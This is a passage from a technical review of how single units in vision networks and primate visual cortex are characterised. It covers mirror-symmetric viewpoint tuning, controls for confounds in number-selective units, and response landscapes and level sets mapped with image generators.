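*Similarities and differences* suggested that some double peaks might come from training on mirrored copies of photographs. Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, tested how training produces such symmetry. They rendered 225 objects from nine viewpoints, from one profile to the other in steps of 22.5°, and measured how similar a layer's activity was for each pair of views. Their index, which describes a whole layer rather than a single unit, is the correlation between this table of similarities and the same table with left and right views swapped. For faces, chairs and aeroplanes, it rose from below 0.1 in AlexNet's convolutional layers to above 0.6 in FC6.

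They explain the rise in two steps. Let *f*(*x*) be the feature maps for image *x*, *g* a left–right reflection, and *h* an operation that pools each map over all positions. If training makes the maps for a mirrored image close to mirrored copies of the original maps, then *f*(*g*(*x*)) = *g*(*f*(*x*)). Pooling ignores position, so

*h*(*f*(*g*(*x*))) = *h*(*g*(*f*(*x*))) = *h*(*f*(*x*))

The pooled units therefore respond equally to an image and its reflection. To find out what kind of training produces this symmetry, Farzmahdi and colleagues trained networks on photographs of house numbers. Training on the original photographs produced little mirror symmetry in the responses to faces. The symmetry appeared when they mirrored half of the digits and kept the same labels, but was low again when they gave the mirrored digits separate labels. The training therefore needs both mirrored images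 and a task that requires the network to respond the same way to an image and its reflection.

The distance between the two peaks then depends on the object, so the same unit could have different peak spacings for a face and a bent wire. Views of a symmetrical face turned equally far to the left and right are mirror images, so a unit that responds most at 30° will also respond at −30°. A bent wire has no such symmetry, but its outlines from the front and back are mirror images, so the peaks are 180° apart.

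Farzmahdi and colleagues tested whether these peaks depend on the view of the whole object. For each object, they chose an FC6 unit with a strongly symmetrical curve and located the pixels that contributed most to its response. Keeping only those pixels preserved the symmetrical curve, and greying them out removed it. The symmetry largely remained when they shuffled the important patches. A double peak can therefore come from a local feature, such as a wheel or nose, that is visible from both sides. Because they chose the units for their symmetry, the test can't show how common this is. Reflection also doesn't explain curves with many irregular peaks. The one vision transformer they tested did not show the same rise in symmetry.

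### Viewpoint, style and colour in a whole layer

Aubry and Russell (2015), in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, asked how much of a layer's activity depends on viewpoint and how much on which object is shown. They rendered 3D models of objects, including 1,261 chairs and 485 cars, and used "style" to mean the differences between models in the same category. In the rotation experiment, they showed each model from 36 directions.

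They split a layer's activity, after subtracting its overall average, into three parts:

*F*(*v*, *m*) = *F*ᵥ(*v*) + *F*ₘ(*m*) + Δ(*v*, *m*)

*F*ᵥ(*v*) is the average for viewpoint *v* across all models, *F*ₘ(*m*) is the average for model *m* across all viewpoints, and the residual Δ is whatever the sum of these averages doesn't explain. Since every model appears at every viewpoint, the three parts are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the total variance.

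For example, suppose a unit's response is 4 to one chair seen from the left, and 0 to that chair from the right and to a second chair from either side. Viewpoint, style and the residual then each account for a third of its variance. If its response were 4 to both chairs from the left, viewpoint would account for all of it. Aubry and Russell did this calculation for all the units in a layer together. A viewpoint share of 25 per cent could therefore mean that every unit depends partly on viewpoint, or, if the units vary equally, that a quarter of them depend only on viewpoint and the rest don't depend on it at all. Applying the formula to each unit separately would show which factors it depends on, but their figures can't.

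They also moved and resized the models. The table gives averages over five categories, with rotation, position and size counted together as viewpoint. Pool5 is the pooled output of the last convolutional layer.

| Network and layer | Viewpoint | Style | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, Pool5 | 26.4% | 28.2% | 45.0% |
| AlexNet, FC6 | 19.4% | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| AlexNet, FC7 | 15.6% | 49.4% | 35.0% |
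| VGG, Pool5 | 21.2% | 26.4% | 52.4% |
| VGG, FC6 | 16.4% | 44.3% | 39.3% |
| VGG, FC7 | 12.3% | 56.2% | 31.5% |

In later layers, style's share rises and viewpoint's falls, and the smaller residual means that the two combine more additively. Because these are shares, viewpoint's can fall simply because responses to style grow. The shares also depend on the range of images, so rendering only front views, or a set of nearly identical chairs, would change them.

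The effect of colour depended more on the training task. When Aubry and Russell varied the background colour together with style, colour accounted for 35.1 per cent of the variance in FC7 of a network trained to recognise places, compared with 14.4 per cent in the same architecture trained on objects. They suggest that colour is a better clue to the type of scene than to the type of object.

To check the results on photographs, they matched photographs of chairs with the most similar renderings. The matched rendering's orientation was within 20° of the correct one for 60 per cent of photographs using Pool5, 39 per cent using FC6 and 26 per cent using FC7. Guessing would be right about 11 per cent of the time, so FC7 still carries some information about viewpoint. Photographs of objects from 41 viewpoints showed the same trend as the renderings, but more weakly. In AlexNet, the viewpoint share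 fell only from 35.4 per cent in Pool5 to 29.5 per cent in FC7.

### Rendered scenes in current models

Not all newer models lose this information in their last layers. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) tested successive layers of several transformers on problems with rendered scenes and block figures. For most problems, accuracy was good in early and middle layers, then fell towards the last layers in most models but not in DINOv3. For the hardest block figures, only deep layers of the largest DINOv3 model kept useful information. These tests again measured whole layers. The lighting sweep by Fel and colleagues, described earlier, came closer to measuring a single feature because it followed one block of directions in DINOv3.

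In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, Peize Ding (2026) separated the effects of viewing direction from those of image position by fixing where objects appear in the image. Each scene contained a red and a blue sphere on a chequered floor. As the camera moved, the renderer adjusted its aim and zoom to keep both spheres' centres at the same pixels. Viewing direction could still change the spheres' apparent size, their shading and shadows, and the look of the floor.

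Linear decoders recovered the viewing direction to within a few degrees from the activity of eight models, including DINOv2, CLIP and several image generators. However, a small network that received only measurements of the spheres and their shadows did equally well. When Ding tested camera positions far from those used to fit the decoders, errors stayed between 6° and 8° for seven of the eight models but rose to 63° for the small network. A smooth viewpoint curve over a limited set of camera positions could therefore reflect little more than shadow size, and testing new positions is a way to find out.

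Ding also looked for a form of coding that all scenes share. Let **h**(α) be the difference between the activity at the two spheres when the viewing direction is α, after subtracting its average along the camera's path. The model is

**h**(α) ≈ **w**₁ cos α + **w**₂ sin α

with the same **w**₁ and **w**₂ for every scene. This shared plane explained between 41 per cent of the variance in new scenes, for SigLIP, and 87 per cent, for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3. The plane belongs to a population, but it has a consequence for single coordinates. Within the plane, each coordinate follows one sine wave and so has one broad peak per turn. Any additional peaks must come from the variance that the plane leaves out.

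Fixing the centres didn't remove every confound. The decoders Ding tested in detail, those for DINOv2 and the image generator PixArt-α, failed at distant camera positions with cylinders and with cubes aligned to the pair. Those positions also had unfamiliar camera heights, which change how much of a cylinder's top is visible, so the experiment can't separate the effect of height from that of distance. With scanned household objects, no model had a plane shared across pairs of objects, although each pair had its own.

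Ding also tested whether PixArt-α uses the plane. Removing it from one block raised the decoding error in the next block from 7° to 37°, while removing a random plane had almost no effect. But setting the plane to a new direction during image generation changed the spheres' material and shadows and moved the viewpoint by at most 7°, although the requested turn was 90° or 180°. The plane carries information about viewpoint to later blocks, but it doesn't control the viewpoint of the generated image.

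## Dot displays and units that seem tuned to number

A sweep cannot vary only the number of dots in an image, because adding dots also changes their size, total area or total edge length. A unit that responds to one of these other quantities can easily look tuned to number.

People and many animals can estimate how many items a scene contains without counting, and physiologists have found neurons in monkeys that respond most strongly to a particular number of items. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, reported similar units in a network trained only to recognise objects, a result researchers have disputed ever since.

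### What changes when the number doubles

For *n* equal dots of radius *r*, the total area is *A* = π*nr*² and the total edge length is *L* = 2π*nr*. Suppose a display has 10 dots of radius 7 pixels, and the experimenter doubles the number while holding one quantity fixed.

| | 10 dots | 20 dots, same radius | 20 dots, same total area | 20 dots, same total edge length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius (pixels) | 7 | 7 | 4.95 | 3.5 |
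| Total area (square pixels) | 1,539 | 3,079 | 1,539 | 770 |
| Total edge length (pixels) | 440 | 880 | 622 | 440 |

If the number of dots doubles and the total area stays fixed, each dot must have half its original area. Its radius then falls by a factor of √2, and the total edge length rises by 41 per cent. Keeping the edge length fixed instead halves the total area. Total area *A* and total edge length *L* can't both stay fixed when the number changes, because *n* = *L*²/(4π*A*). Density also doubles unless the dots spread over a region twice as large, which changes the extent of the display.

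Experimenters use several matched sets of images, each holding different quantities fixed. A unit that responds to number should have the same tuning curve in every set.

### Number units in an object classifier

Nasr and colleagues trained a convolutional network with eight convolutional and five pooling layers on ImageNet, and it classified 49.9 per cent of new photographs correctly. They then removed the classifier and recorded from the last convolutional layer, which has 768 feature maps of 7 × 7 positions. They counted each position as a separate unit, which gives 37,632 units but only 768 different computations.

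The displays contained 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 30 items. In the standard set, the dots had a radius of about 7 pixels. The first control set kept the total area of the dots at 1,200 square pixels and the average distance between them at 90 to 100 pixels. The second control set mixed circles, rectangles, ellipses and triangles, and kept the circumference of their convex hull (the tightest outline without dents that encloses all the items) constant. Each set had seven images for each number, making 336 images in total.

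Edge length rises with number in the first two sets, from 44 to about 1,320 pixels in the standard set and from 123 to 673 in the control. At about eight dots, both sets have an edge length of about 350 pixels. A unit tuned to that edge length would therefore seem to prefer eight dots in both sets, and only the widths of its tuning curves would differ.

Nasr and colleagues looked for number-selective units with a two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the differences between groups of images with the variation within each group. A unit passed if number had a significant effect on its response (*p* < 0.01) but neither the stimulus set nor the interaction between set and number did. The interaction would reveal the edge-length unit, because it measures whether the shape of the tuning curve depends on the set.

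Of the units tested, 3,601 (9.6 per cent) passed. A unit with random responses would pass with a probability of about 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99, so chance would produce roughly 370 such units. That estimate relies on the ANOVA's usual assumptions, which activations with many zeros don't satisfy. A shuffle test like the one for orientation would give a safer estimate, but it could rule out only chance as an explanation, not area or edge length.

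The control sets are also weakest for the numbers that most of the selective units preferred. The convex hull was constant only for displays of more than four items, but 2,430 of the selective units (67 per cent) preferred one, two or four.

### Tuning curves on linear and logarithmic scales

Nasr and colleagues defined a unit's preferred number as the one that produced its highest average response. They then averaged the response curves of all units with the same preferred number and rescaled each average to run from 0 to 1. On a linear axis, these curves fall more steeply towards small numbers than towards large ones, and they widen as the preferred number increases. On a logarithmic axis, they are nearly symmetrical and about equally wide.

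A bell curve on a logarithmic axis has this form:

*R*(*n*) = exp[−(log₂ *n* − log₂ *p*)² / 2σ²]

Here *p* is the preferred number and σ is the width. If σ is 1, a unit that prefers 8 responds at 61 per cent of its maximum to both 4 and 16, although 16 is twice as far away on a linear axis. A unit that prefers 16 responds at the same level to 8 and 32, so its curve is twice as wide on a linear axis. People and animals show a matching pattern of errors, finding it harder to tell 20 from 22 than 2 from 4. But bell curves fitted about equally well on square-root, cube-root and logarithmic axes, so the data support some compression of large numbers but not the logarithm in particular.

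The peaks are weaker evidence of tuning than they look, because sorting units by their highest response guarantees a peak at the preferred number. If each unit's 16 averages were pure noise, the pooled curve would still spike there and be flat everywhere else. The evidence for tuning is the gradual slope on either side of the peak. Choosing the preferred number from half of the images and plotting the responses to the other half would remove the artifact from sorting.

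A peak at either end of the range is also ambiguous, because a response that rises or falls throughout the range reaches its maximum there. About 35 per cent of the selective units preferred either 1 or 30. Nasr and colleagues classed units as "summation units", whose responses steadily increase or decrease, if a straight line explained more than half of the variance in the tuning curve. Only 0.5 per cent of the layer's units met this definition. However, a response proportional to 1/*n* falls with every added dot, yet a straight line explains only 46 per cent of its variance over these 16 numbers, so the analysis would count a unit with this response as tuned to one.

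Nasr and colleagues tested whether the selective units could support a judgement of number by training a small network on the units' responses to decide whether two displays had the same number of dots. The network was right for 81 per cent of new pairs, against 50 per cent for guessing. When it was wrong, the units' responses to their preferred number averaged 91 per cent of the level in correct trials. The selected units therefore carry information about number. Later studies examined whether they carry more of it than the units that failed the ANOVA.

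### Number units without training

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, found number-selective units in an AlexNet with randomised weights. An earlier conference abstract, *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2020), describes how they made the network by randomly rearranging the weights within each convolutional layer of a trained AlexNet. This destroys the learned patterns but preserves the overall distribution of the weights, which also results from training.

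Untrained networks give the same result. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, gave Nasr and colleagues' architecture random weights, and 12.8 per cent of the units passed the ANOVA, more than in the trained network. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, found 7.7 per cent in an untrained AlexNet and 5.7 per cent in a trained one. The curvature model had also fitted some units in an untrained AlexNet moderately well.

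Kim and colleagues explain the tuning as a sum of units in earlier layers whose responses rise or fall with number. A simple example shows how this could work. Suppose one unit's response is √*n* and another's is 30 − *n*. A later unit multiplies the first by 8, adds the second, and subtracts 40:

*z* = 8√*n* + (30 − *n*) − 40

The result is −3 for one dot (which the network sets to zero), 2 for four dots, 5 for nine, 6 for sixteen, 5 for twenty-five and 3.8 for thirty. The unit responds most strongly to 16 dots, although neither of its inputs peaks between the extremes. Changing the weight from 8 to 4 moves the peak to four dots. The curve is symmetrical on a square-root axis, where 9 and 25 are equally far from 16, so the shape of the inputs can produce compressed tuning. Random weights would produce many such combinations. The inputs don't have to represent number, since one could vary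 with edge length and the other with the amount of blank background.

Nasr and colleagues concluded that summation units were unnecessary, because removing them from the last three layers left the number-selective units largely unchanged. But they counted only units that had passed the ANOVA as summation units. A unit whose response rises with both number and area would fail the ANOVA, so it would have stayed in the network and could still have supplied the rising input. The two findings are therefore compatible. *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* (2021) also favours summation as the more general mechanism, and describes an older network, trained to reconstruct images of up to 32 objects, in which some units' responses changed steadily with number.

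Kim and colleagues' university, KAIST, presented the finding as evidence that innate abilities can arise from the statistics of a network's connections. Zhang and Wu argued instead that the test is at fault if a random network passes it.

### What more images do to the test

Zhang and Wu mainly objected that 336 images are too few to classify 37,632 units. They repeated the ANOVA on the object classifier with more images for each combination of number and set. The share of selective units fell from 9.6 per cent with seven images to about 2 per cent with 20 and to zero with 80. They concluded that the network has no number sense.

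The fall to zero suggests that every unit in the object classifier is at least slightly affected by the stimulus set, not that no unit responds to number. To pass, a unit must show *no* significant effect of stimulus set, and with few images the test can easily miss a real effect. Suppose the three sets shift a unit's average response slightly, so that the variance between sets is 2 per cent of the variance among images of the same set and number. The ANOVA would miss this shift about 61 per cent of the time with seven images per combination, 7 per cent with 20, and practically never with 80. Adding images also makes a real effect of number easier to detect.

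Zhang and Wu also trained a network to name the number of items. On new displays of the same kind, it was 95.6 per cent accurate and 68.4 per cent of its units passed the selectivity test. About 60 per cent still passed with 100 images per combination, so units can pass with a large sample if training has made them insensitive to the differences between the sets. When the sizes of the items varied 50 per cent more than in training, accuracy fell to 64.2 per cent, and no units passed with 100 images per combination. Guessing among 16 numbers would be right only 6 per cent of the time, so a layer can evidently support fairly good judgements of number without any selective units.

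*CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity* (Brandes, Groot and Alhama, 2025) reports a similar result with 16,000 rendered images of everyday objects, such as bottles and doughnuts. In a network trained on object recognition, 0.39 per cent of the units passed the ANOVA, and most of these responded most strongly to a single object. In a network trained to classify number, only 0.05 per cent passed, although the network scored 0.64 on the familiar objects, where 1 is perfect. Both shares are below the 1 per cent that random responses would give. With this many images, the ANOVA mainly rejects units that respond to anything besides number.

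The share of units that pass is thus a poor measure of number tuning, because it depends on how many images the experimenter shows. It would be more informative to report how much of each unit's variance comes from number, from stimulus set and from their interaction. One could then require the last two to be small instead of undetectable. In the published reviews of Zhang and Wu's NeurIPS paper, one reviewer pointed out that a number sense doesn't require number-selective units and suggested training a linear classifier on the whole layer instead.

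### From dots to objects and scenes

Nasr and colleagues selected their units with dot displays, so the units might respond to something specific to dots. Chapalain, Thirion and Eger (2024), in *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity*, replaced the dots with photorealistic rendered scenes. Brandes and colleagues report that the units Chapalain and colleagues had selected with dots didn't support better-than-chance judgements of number in those scenes. Excluding number-selective units even improved a decoder's judgements from the rest of the layer.

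This is strong evidence against treating the selected units as general number detectors, but it also shows that a trained network carries information about number in complex scenes. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* (2023) likewise found that a trained AlexNet represented number across groups of units, and that this depended on training. This may be because objects in a scene must be separated from the background before they can be counted, which is trivial for white dots on black.

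Brandes and colleagues, by contrast, could decode number only poorly from their object-trained network. They suggest that their task was harder than the earlier one because it used 16 closely spaced numbers rather than six that were farther apart. *Reassessing Number-Detector Units in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) used pruning to keep only the units most relevant to behaviour, and found that number-detector units weren't critical to how the population represents number.

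Cho and colleagues explain how training can matter even if it barely changes the share of selective units. A linear classifier choosing the display with more dots was 84.5 per cent accurate with an untrained AlexNet and 85.4 per cent with a trained one. They then used displays of black and white dots and asked which had the larger proportion of white. In the critical pairs, that display had fewer white dots (for example, three out of four versus six out of twelve). Accuracy was 49.9 per cent for the untrained network, no better than guessing, and 60.6 per cent for the trained one.

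To see what had changed, Cho and colleagues found the few directions in the layer's activity that varied most with number and the few that varied most with proportion. Training increased the angle between the two groups of directions in all 12 architectures they tested. When they increased the angle artificially, a decoder could read each quantity about as accurately as before, but removing the directions for one then impaired the readout of the other less. This separation of number from proportion doesn't by itself show that number is separate from area or edge length.

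### Distinguishing number from its correlates

Psychologists have had the same dispute about people. Lourenco, Aulet and colleagues (2017) argued that children may represent number independently of other magnitudes from early on, in response to the claim that confounds in the stimuli make it virtually impossible to study number separately. Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, gave people and networks the same comparison task, with displays designed to measure how much each non-numerical feature contributes. A 2019 preprint on the same question, *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines*, found that number was the main influence on both people's and networks' choices. Continuous features such as area also had a significant effect, so an all-or-nothing test for number units seems too simple.

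The most direct test of a single unit is to vary the number and size of the dots independently and see whether its preferred number changes. Suppose a unit prefers four dots with a radius of 8 pixels, and the experimenter halves the radius. If the unit is tuned to total area, it will now prefer 16 dots. If it is tuned to total edge length, it will prefer eight. If it is tuned to number, it will still prefer four. Doubling the area over which the dots are spread tests for density in the same way, since a unit tuned to density would then prefer eight.

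Testing units whose responses increase with the number of dots requires displays in which number conflicts with total area and edge length. Ten dots with a radius of 12 pixels have nearly three times the total area of 20 dots with a radius of 5 pixels, and 20 per cent more edge length. A unit that responds more strongly to the 20 small dots can't be responding to greater area or edge length, though it could still be responding to density or to small dot size.

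Another useful comparison uses dots joined in pairs by thin lines. Cutting a one-pixel gap in each line turns 10 joined items into 20 separate ones but barely changes the area, edge length or extent. A unit tuned to the number of separate items should respond differently to the two displays.

The experimenter should also test the units on images that weren't used to select them, including new shapes and photographs. *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* (2023) partially applied this rule, running the ANOVA before and after training a network on number and counting a unit as stable only if it passed both times with the same preferred number. But repeating the test doesn't remove a confound present both times, so the second set of images should break the correlations in the first.

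Even a unit that passes all these tests might have no effect on the network's judgements. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) distinguishes sensitivity to number from specificity to it, and treats a causal role as a further requirement. It cites an experiment in which inactivating number-sensitive neurons in monkeys stopped the animals' responses to number. In a network, researchers can set the selected units' activations to zero and compare the drop in performance with the drop after silencing equally active units that failed the tests. Silencing units that prefer four should mainly impair judgements about numbers near four.

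*Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (2021) tested units that respond most strongly to displays with no dots by removing them. This specifically impaired the network's judgements of zero, so the units have a causal role in those judgements. But an empty display also has no edges and no dot area, and removing units that signal a blank image would have the same effect.

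## Response landscapes over images from generative models

An experimenter who sweeps gratings, arcs or dots must decide in advance what to vary. A generative model, which is a network that turns a list of numbers called a latent vector into an image, makes that decision unnecessary. Its training makes similar vectors produce similar images. If *G*(**z**) is the image for vector **z**, and *f* is a unit's response to an image, then *f*(*G*(**z**)) is a response landscape over the vectors. The experimenter can search this landscape for high points and sweep the area around them.

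### From a search to a heat map

Binxu Wang and Carlos Ponce mapped both neurons and network units this way in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*. Their image generator, DeePSim, takes vectors of 4,096 numbers. They first searched for an image that strongly excited the neuron or unit. The search resembled the genetic algorithm that Srinath and colleagues used for solid shapes, but it altered the vectors from one batch of images to the next until the responses levelled off. It uses only the responses, not their gradient, so it works in a living brain as well as in a network.

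The next step is to choose what to vary around the best image. A full grid is impossible, since even two values for each of the 4,096 numbers would take about 10¹²³³ images. Instead, they used principal component analysis to find the three perpendicular directions **e**₁, **e**₂ and **e**₃ along which the vectors had varied most during the search. They kept the vector's length *R* fixed, because changing it mainly changes the image's contrast, and varied only its direction. With a longitude θ and a latitude φ, one can write the vectors as

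**z**(θ, φ) = *R* (**e**₁ cos θ cos φ + **e**₂ sin θ cos φ + **e**₃ sin φ)

Both angles run from −90° to 90°, which covers half a sphere. A heat map shows the responses to images generated at each point of a regular grid of angles, much like the maps of orientation and radius for drawn arcs.

A response landscape shows how a unit's response changes as complex images vary smoothly in colour, texture and form. It also covers a region where the unit responds strongly, whereas a badly chosen family of drawings might not excite the unit at all. But the axes don't correspond to named properties, and one step along them may change hue, outline and texture together, so the effects of these properties are confounded, as they are in photographs. The axes also come from a separate search for each unit, so one can't overlay two units' maps as one can with maps made from arcs. Each map is only a two-dimensional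 slice and contains only images that the generator can produce.

### Level sets of one peak and of two

Since the axes have no names, it makes sense to look for properties of the map that don't depend on them. One is the shape of its level sets. A level set contains all the images that produce the same response *c*:

Ω(*c*) = { *G*(**z**) : *f*(*G*(**z**)) = *c* }

A level set is the set of points that produce the same response. On a two-dimensional map it is a contour line, and in a space with *d* dimensions it generally has *d* − 1 dimensions. Moving along a level set changes the image but not the response, so every level set describes an invariance, even if that invariance has no name. Ding and colleagues explored a region similar to a level set when they generated varied images for mouse neurons, because all the images had to keep the response high.

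Two simple surfaces show how level sets reveal peaks. The first has a single peak at the centre:

*f*₁(*x*, *y*) = exp[−(*x*² + *y*²) / 2]

Its level set at height *c* is a circle of radius √(−2 ln *c*), which is 0.46 at a height of 0.9 and 1.18 at 0.5. The second surface has a peak of height 1 on the right and a peak of height 0.8 on the left:

*f*₂(*x*, *y*) = exp[−((*x* − 2)² + *y*²) / 2] + 0.8 exp[−((*x* + 2)² + *y*²) / 2]

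| Height | One peak | Two peaks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | One loop | One loop, around the higher peak |
| 0.5 | One loop | Two loops, one around each peak |
| 0.1 | One loop | One loop, around both peaks |

On the second surface, the number of loops changes at 0.8, the height of the lower peak, and at about 0.24, the height of the pass between the peaks. Morse theory shows that the topology of the level sets (how many separate pieces they have, and whether each piece is closed) can change only at the height of a peak, a low point or a pass. Counting the pieces at successive heights can therefore reveal additional peaks.

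On a real map, contours can also run off the edge, which turns a loop into open lines. *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes* counts loops and lines at 21 evenly spaced heights and summarises them with an index. The index is the number of the last level, moving down from the top, at which the contour is still a single loop. A low index means that one isolated peak accounts for most of the map's response range.

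The index is 18 for the surface with two peaks, on a map that includes both. For the single peak, it is 6 if the map extends 1.5 units from the peak in each direction, but 11 if the map extends only 0.5, because the contours reach the edge sooner. A high index can therefore mean either several peaks or a single peak that is broad compared with the map.

### The visual cortex and a convolutional network

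The recordings produced 90 maps from electrodes in macaque visual areas V1, V4 and posterior IT, which picked up either single neurons or small clusters. The index fell from V1 through V4 to IT, with a correlation of −0.57 between the index and position in this sequence. IT maps more often had one sharp peak, while V1 maps more often had several peaks above an already high level of response. Because noise could produce false peaks, the study smoothed each map by an amount based on the measured variability of the responses.

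For comparison, the same procedure was applied to 38,012 units from ten layers of ResNet50-robust, a convolutional network trained to resist small, misleading changes to its input. The index again fell with depth (correlation −0.59). The statistics reported for this correlation imply only about 9,500 maps, a quarter of the stated number of units, but that is still a large sample.

A level set occasionally corresponds to changes in a recognisable property, such as hue. In one IT map, the search found a peak at a round, reddish-pink object. The contour at 80 per cent of the maximum response formed a loop around this peak. Along the loop, the object's colour changed through almost the whole hue circle while its shape stayed roughly the same. The site also responded to photographs of an orange, a green apple and brown toast, although less strongly than to the best image, which suggests that it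 tolerated changes in colour.

Any smooth, isolated peak has loops around it, so the loop alone is not evidence of a special invariance. This loop was informative because the images along it differed mainly in hue. Most level sets had no such simple description. Binxu Wang and Carlos Ponce suggest that a stronger presence of one feature can offset a weaker presence of another, so named transformations, such as rotation, may be only a small fraction of those that leave a response unchanged.

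### Radial basis functions near a peak

A radial basis function is a response that depends only on the distance from one central image, like *f*₁ above. If units in late layers behaved this way, one preferred image and one width would describe each of them completely. *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes* tested this in the network by searching the generator's whole space instead of a two-dimensional slice. For each unit, the study found a peak image *I*₀ and then searched for vectors that minimise

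|*f*(*G*(**z**)) − *c*| + β *D*(*G*(**z**), *I*₀)

The first term keeps the response near *c*. *D* is the perceptual distance between two images, which a separate network estimates. A positive β leads to the nearest image with that response, and a negative β to the farthest. A local search starts at the peak, while a global search starts at a random vector. The study covered 60 units in each of six layers, at 11 response levels, with five kinds of search and 40 repetitions, totaling 792,000 searches.

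Around a perfectly round peak, the nearest and farthest images on a level set are equally far from the peak. For units in the second-to-last layer, the ratio of the farthest local distance to the nearest averaged 1.77, which the study describes as surprisingly close to 1. In middle layers the ratio was much larger, so the response fell quickly in some directions and slowly in others. A ratio of 1.77 still means the image can change almost twice as much in the most tolerant direction as in the least tolerant before the response drops to the same level. The true ratio may be higher, because a search can easily miss the nearest or farthest image.

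On the surface with two peaks, this description holds locally but fails globally. At a height of 0.5, every point on the loop around the higher peak is about 1.18 from that peak, as a radial basis function predicts. But the loop around the other peak extends to 4.97 from the higher peak, where the function predicts a response of almost zero. The global search therefore reaches 4.2 times as far from the higher peak as the local one.

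In the network, global searches also ended farther from the peak than local ones in every layer. The ratio of global to local distance averaged 1.53 and 1.62 in two middle layers and was larger in later layers. The study concludes that units have several separate peaks, and that ridges connect them better in middle layers. This conclusion depends on local searches being able to reach every part of a connected level set. If searches sometimes get stuck, a single winding ridge could look like separate peaks. One could check this by looking for a chain of images between two peaks along which the response stays high.

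A unit with several peaks may still respond to a single feature, because two images that are far apart in perceptual distance can show the same feature at different angles or on different backgrounds. Perceptual distance alone can't distinguish such a unit from a polysemantic one, which responds to unrelated features.

### Two generators in the macaque brain

The results of a search depend on the images its generator can make. To see how much this matters, Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, ran two searches at the same time for each recording site. One used DeePSim, whose images look like textures, and the other used BigGAN, whose images look like photographs of objects. BigGAN takes 256 numbers, half of which determine the kind of object and half its other properties, such as pose. DeePSim can reproduce an arbitrary photograph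 more faithfully than BigGAN, which tends to produce an object whatever the target is.

The main experiment had 154 usable sessions in two monkeys, with images from both generators in random order. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, and its score was the average firing rate from 50 to 200 milliseconds after it appeared. A search counted as successful if the firing rate rose significantly above its level in the first two batches.

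| Area | Sessions | Successful with DeePSim | Successful with BigGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 | 10 (100%) | 0 |
| V4 | 38 | 37 (97%) | 20 (53%) |
| Posterior IT | 106 | 67 (63%) | 65 (61%) |

BigGAN's first images excited the neurons more than DeePSim's did, so its searches had less room to improve. This can't fully explain the results in V1 and V4, because DeePSim's final images also drew higher responses there. In posterior IT, the final responses were about equal. When both searches succeeded at an IT site, the BigGAN search took about 18 batches to get most of the way to its maximum, compared with 22 for DeePSim. BigGAN may have done worse in V1 because it can't vary an edge or texture in the right place without changing the whole object, so the result doesn't mean that V1 neurons ignore photographs of objects.

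At one IT site, the DeePSim search ended with a brown curved surface and the BigGAN search with a bird-like animal on grass. The two images evoked similar firing rates, and the bird's neck had a curved edge like the brown surface's. Wang and Ponce conclude that IT neurons respond to local features like this one, not to whole objects. But the evidence for shared features across all sites is weak. The final images from the two searches had an average similarity of 0.414 when they came from the same site and 0.397 when they came from different sites, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation, so some sites could respond to two unrelated things.

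In convolutional networks, DeePSim images produced higher activations in every layer, even the final one that classifies objects, although the gap was smaller in late layers. IT may differ partly because of timing. Its responses to DeePSim images were stronger from 50 to 90 milliseconds, and its responses to BigGAN images were stronger after 110 milliseconds. Most vision networks produce one response per image, so they have no comparable time course. Wang and Ponce acknowledge that the generators differ in architecture, training and number of dimensions, so the experiment can't show which difference matters.

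They also measured tuning curves along single directions in BigGAN's space, in 55 experiments with four monkeys. Starting from the final vector **z**₀, they moved along a direction **v** and recorded

*r*(α) = *f*(*G*(**z**₀ + α**v**))

They chose the step sizes α so that the image changed by similar amounts along every direction. If the search had succeeded, 342 of 660 curves showed significant tuning, and 52 per cent of these were bell-shaped and 12 per cent were ramps. After unsuccessful searches, only 103 of 436 curves showed tuning, and 25 per cent of these were bell-shaped and 36 per cent were ramps. (The two groups add up to 1,096 curves, although the text gives a total of 1,088.)

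Bell-shaped and ramp-shaped tuning curves can therefore come from different parts of the same landscape. On the surface *f*₁, a line through the peak gives a bell, while the stretch from *x* = 1 to *x* = 2 gives a ramp that falls from 0.61 to 0.14. Physiologists have reported ramp-shaped tuning in neurons that respond to faces, and some of those ramps might turn out to be bells if measured over a wider range of images.

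### Preferred and anti-preferred images

Searching for the peaks of a response landscape reveals little about its lowest regions. In an artificial unit, the response there is often zero throughout. *A Tale of Two Tails* (Gondur, Stan et al., 2026) found that V4 neurons, in addition to their preferred images, have anti-preferred images that reduce their firing below its resting rate.

The first evidence was the skewness of each neuron's responses to photographs. Skewness is the average cube of each response's difference from the mean, in standard deviations. It is 0 for a symmetrical distribution and 2 for an exponential one, which has one long tail of strong responses. The median was 0.87 for 219 V4 neurons and 2.06 for units in a middle layer of the image classifier ResNet50. In the network, the median rose from 0.99 in an early layer to 4.43 in a late one. Other recordings gave medians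 of 1.17 for V1 and 0.69 for IT, so the cortex doesn't show the same rise.

Low skewness is only indirect evidence of anti-preferred images, because noise can also make a distribution look more symmetrical. Symmetrical noise with the same variance as a neuron's true responses would reduce a skewness of 2 to 0.71.

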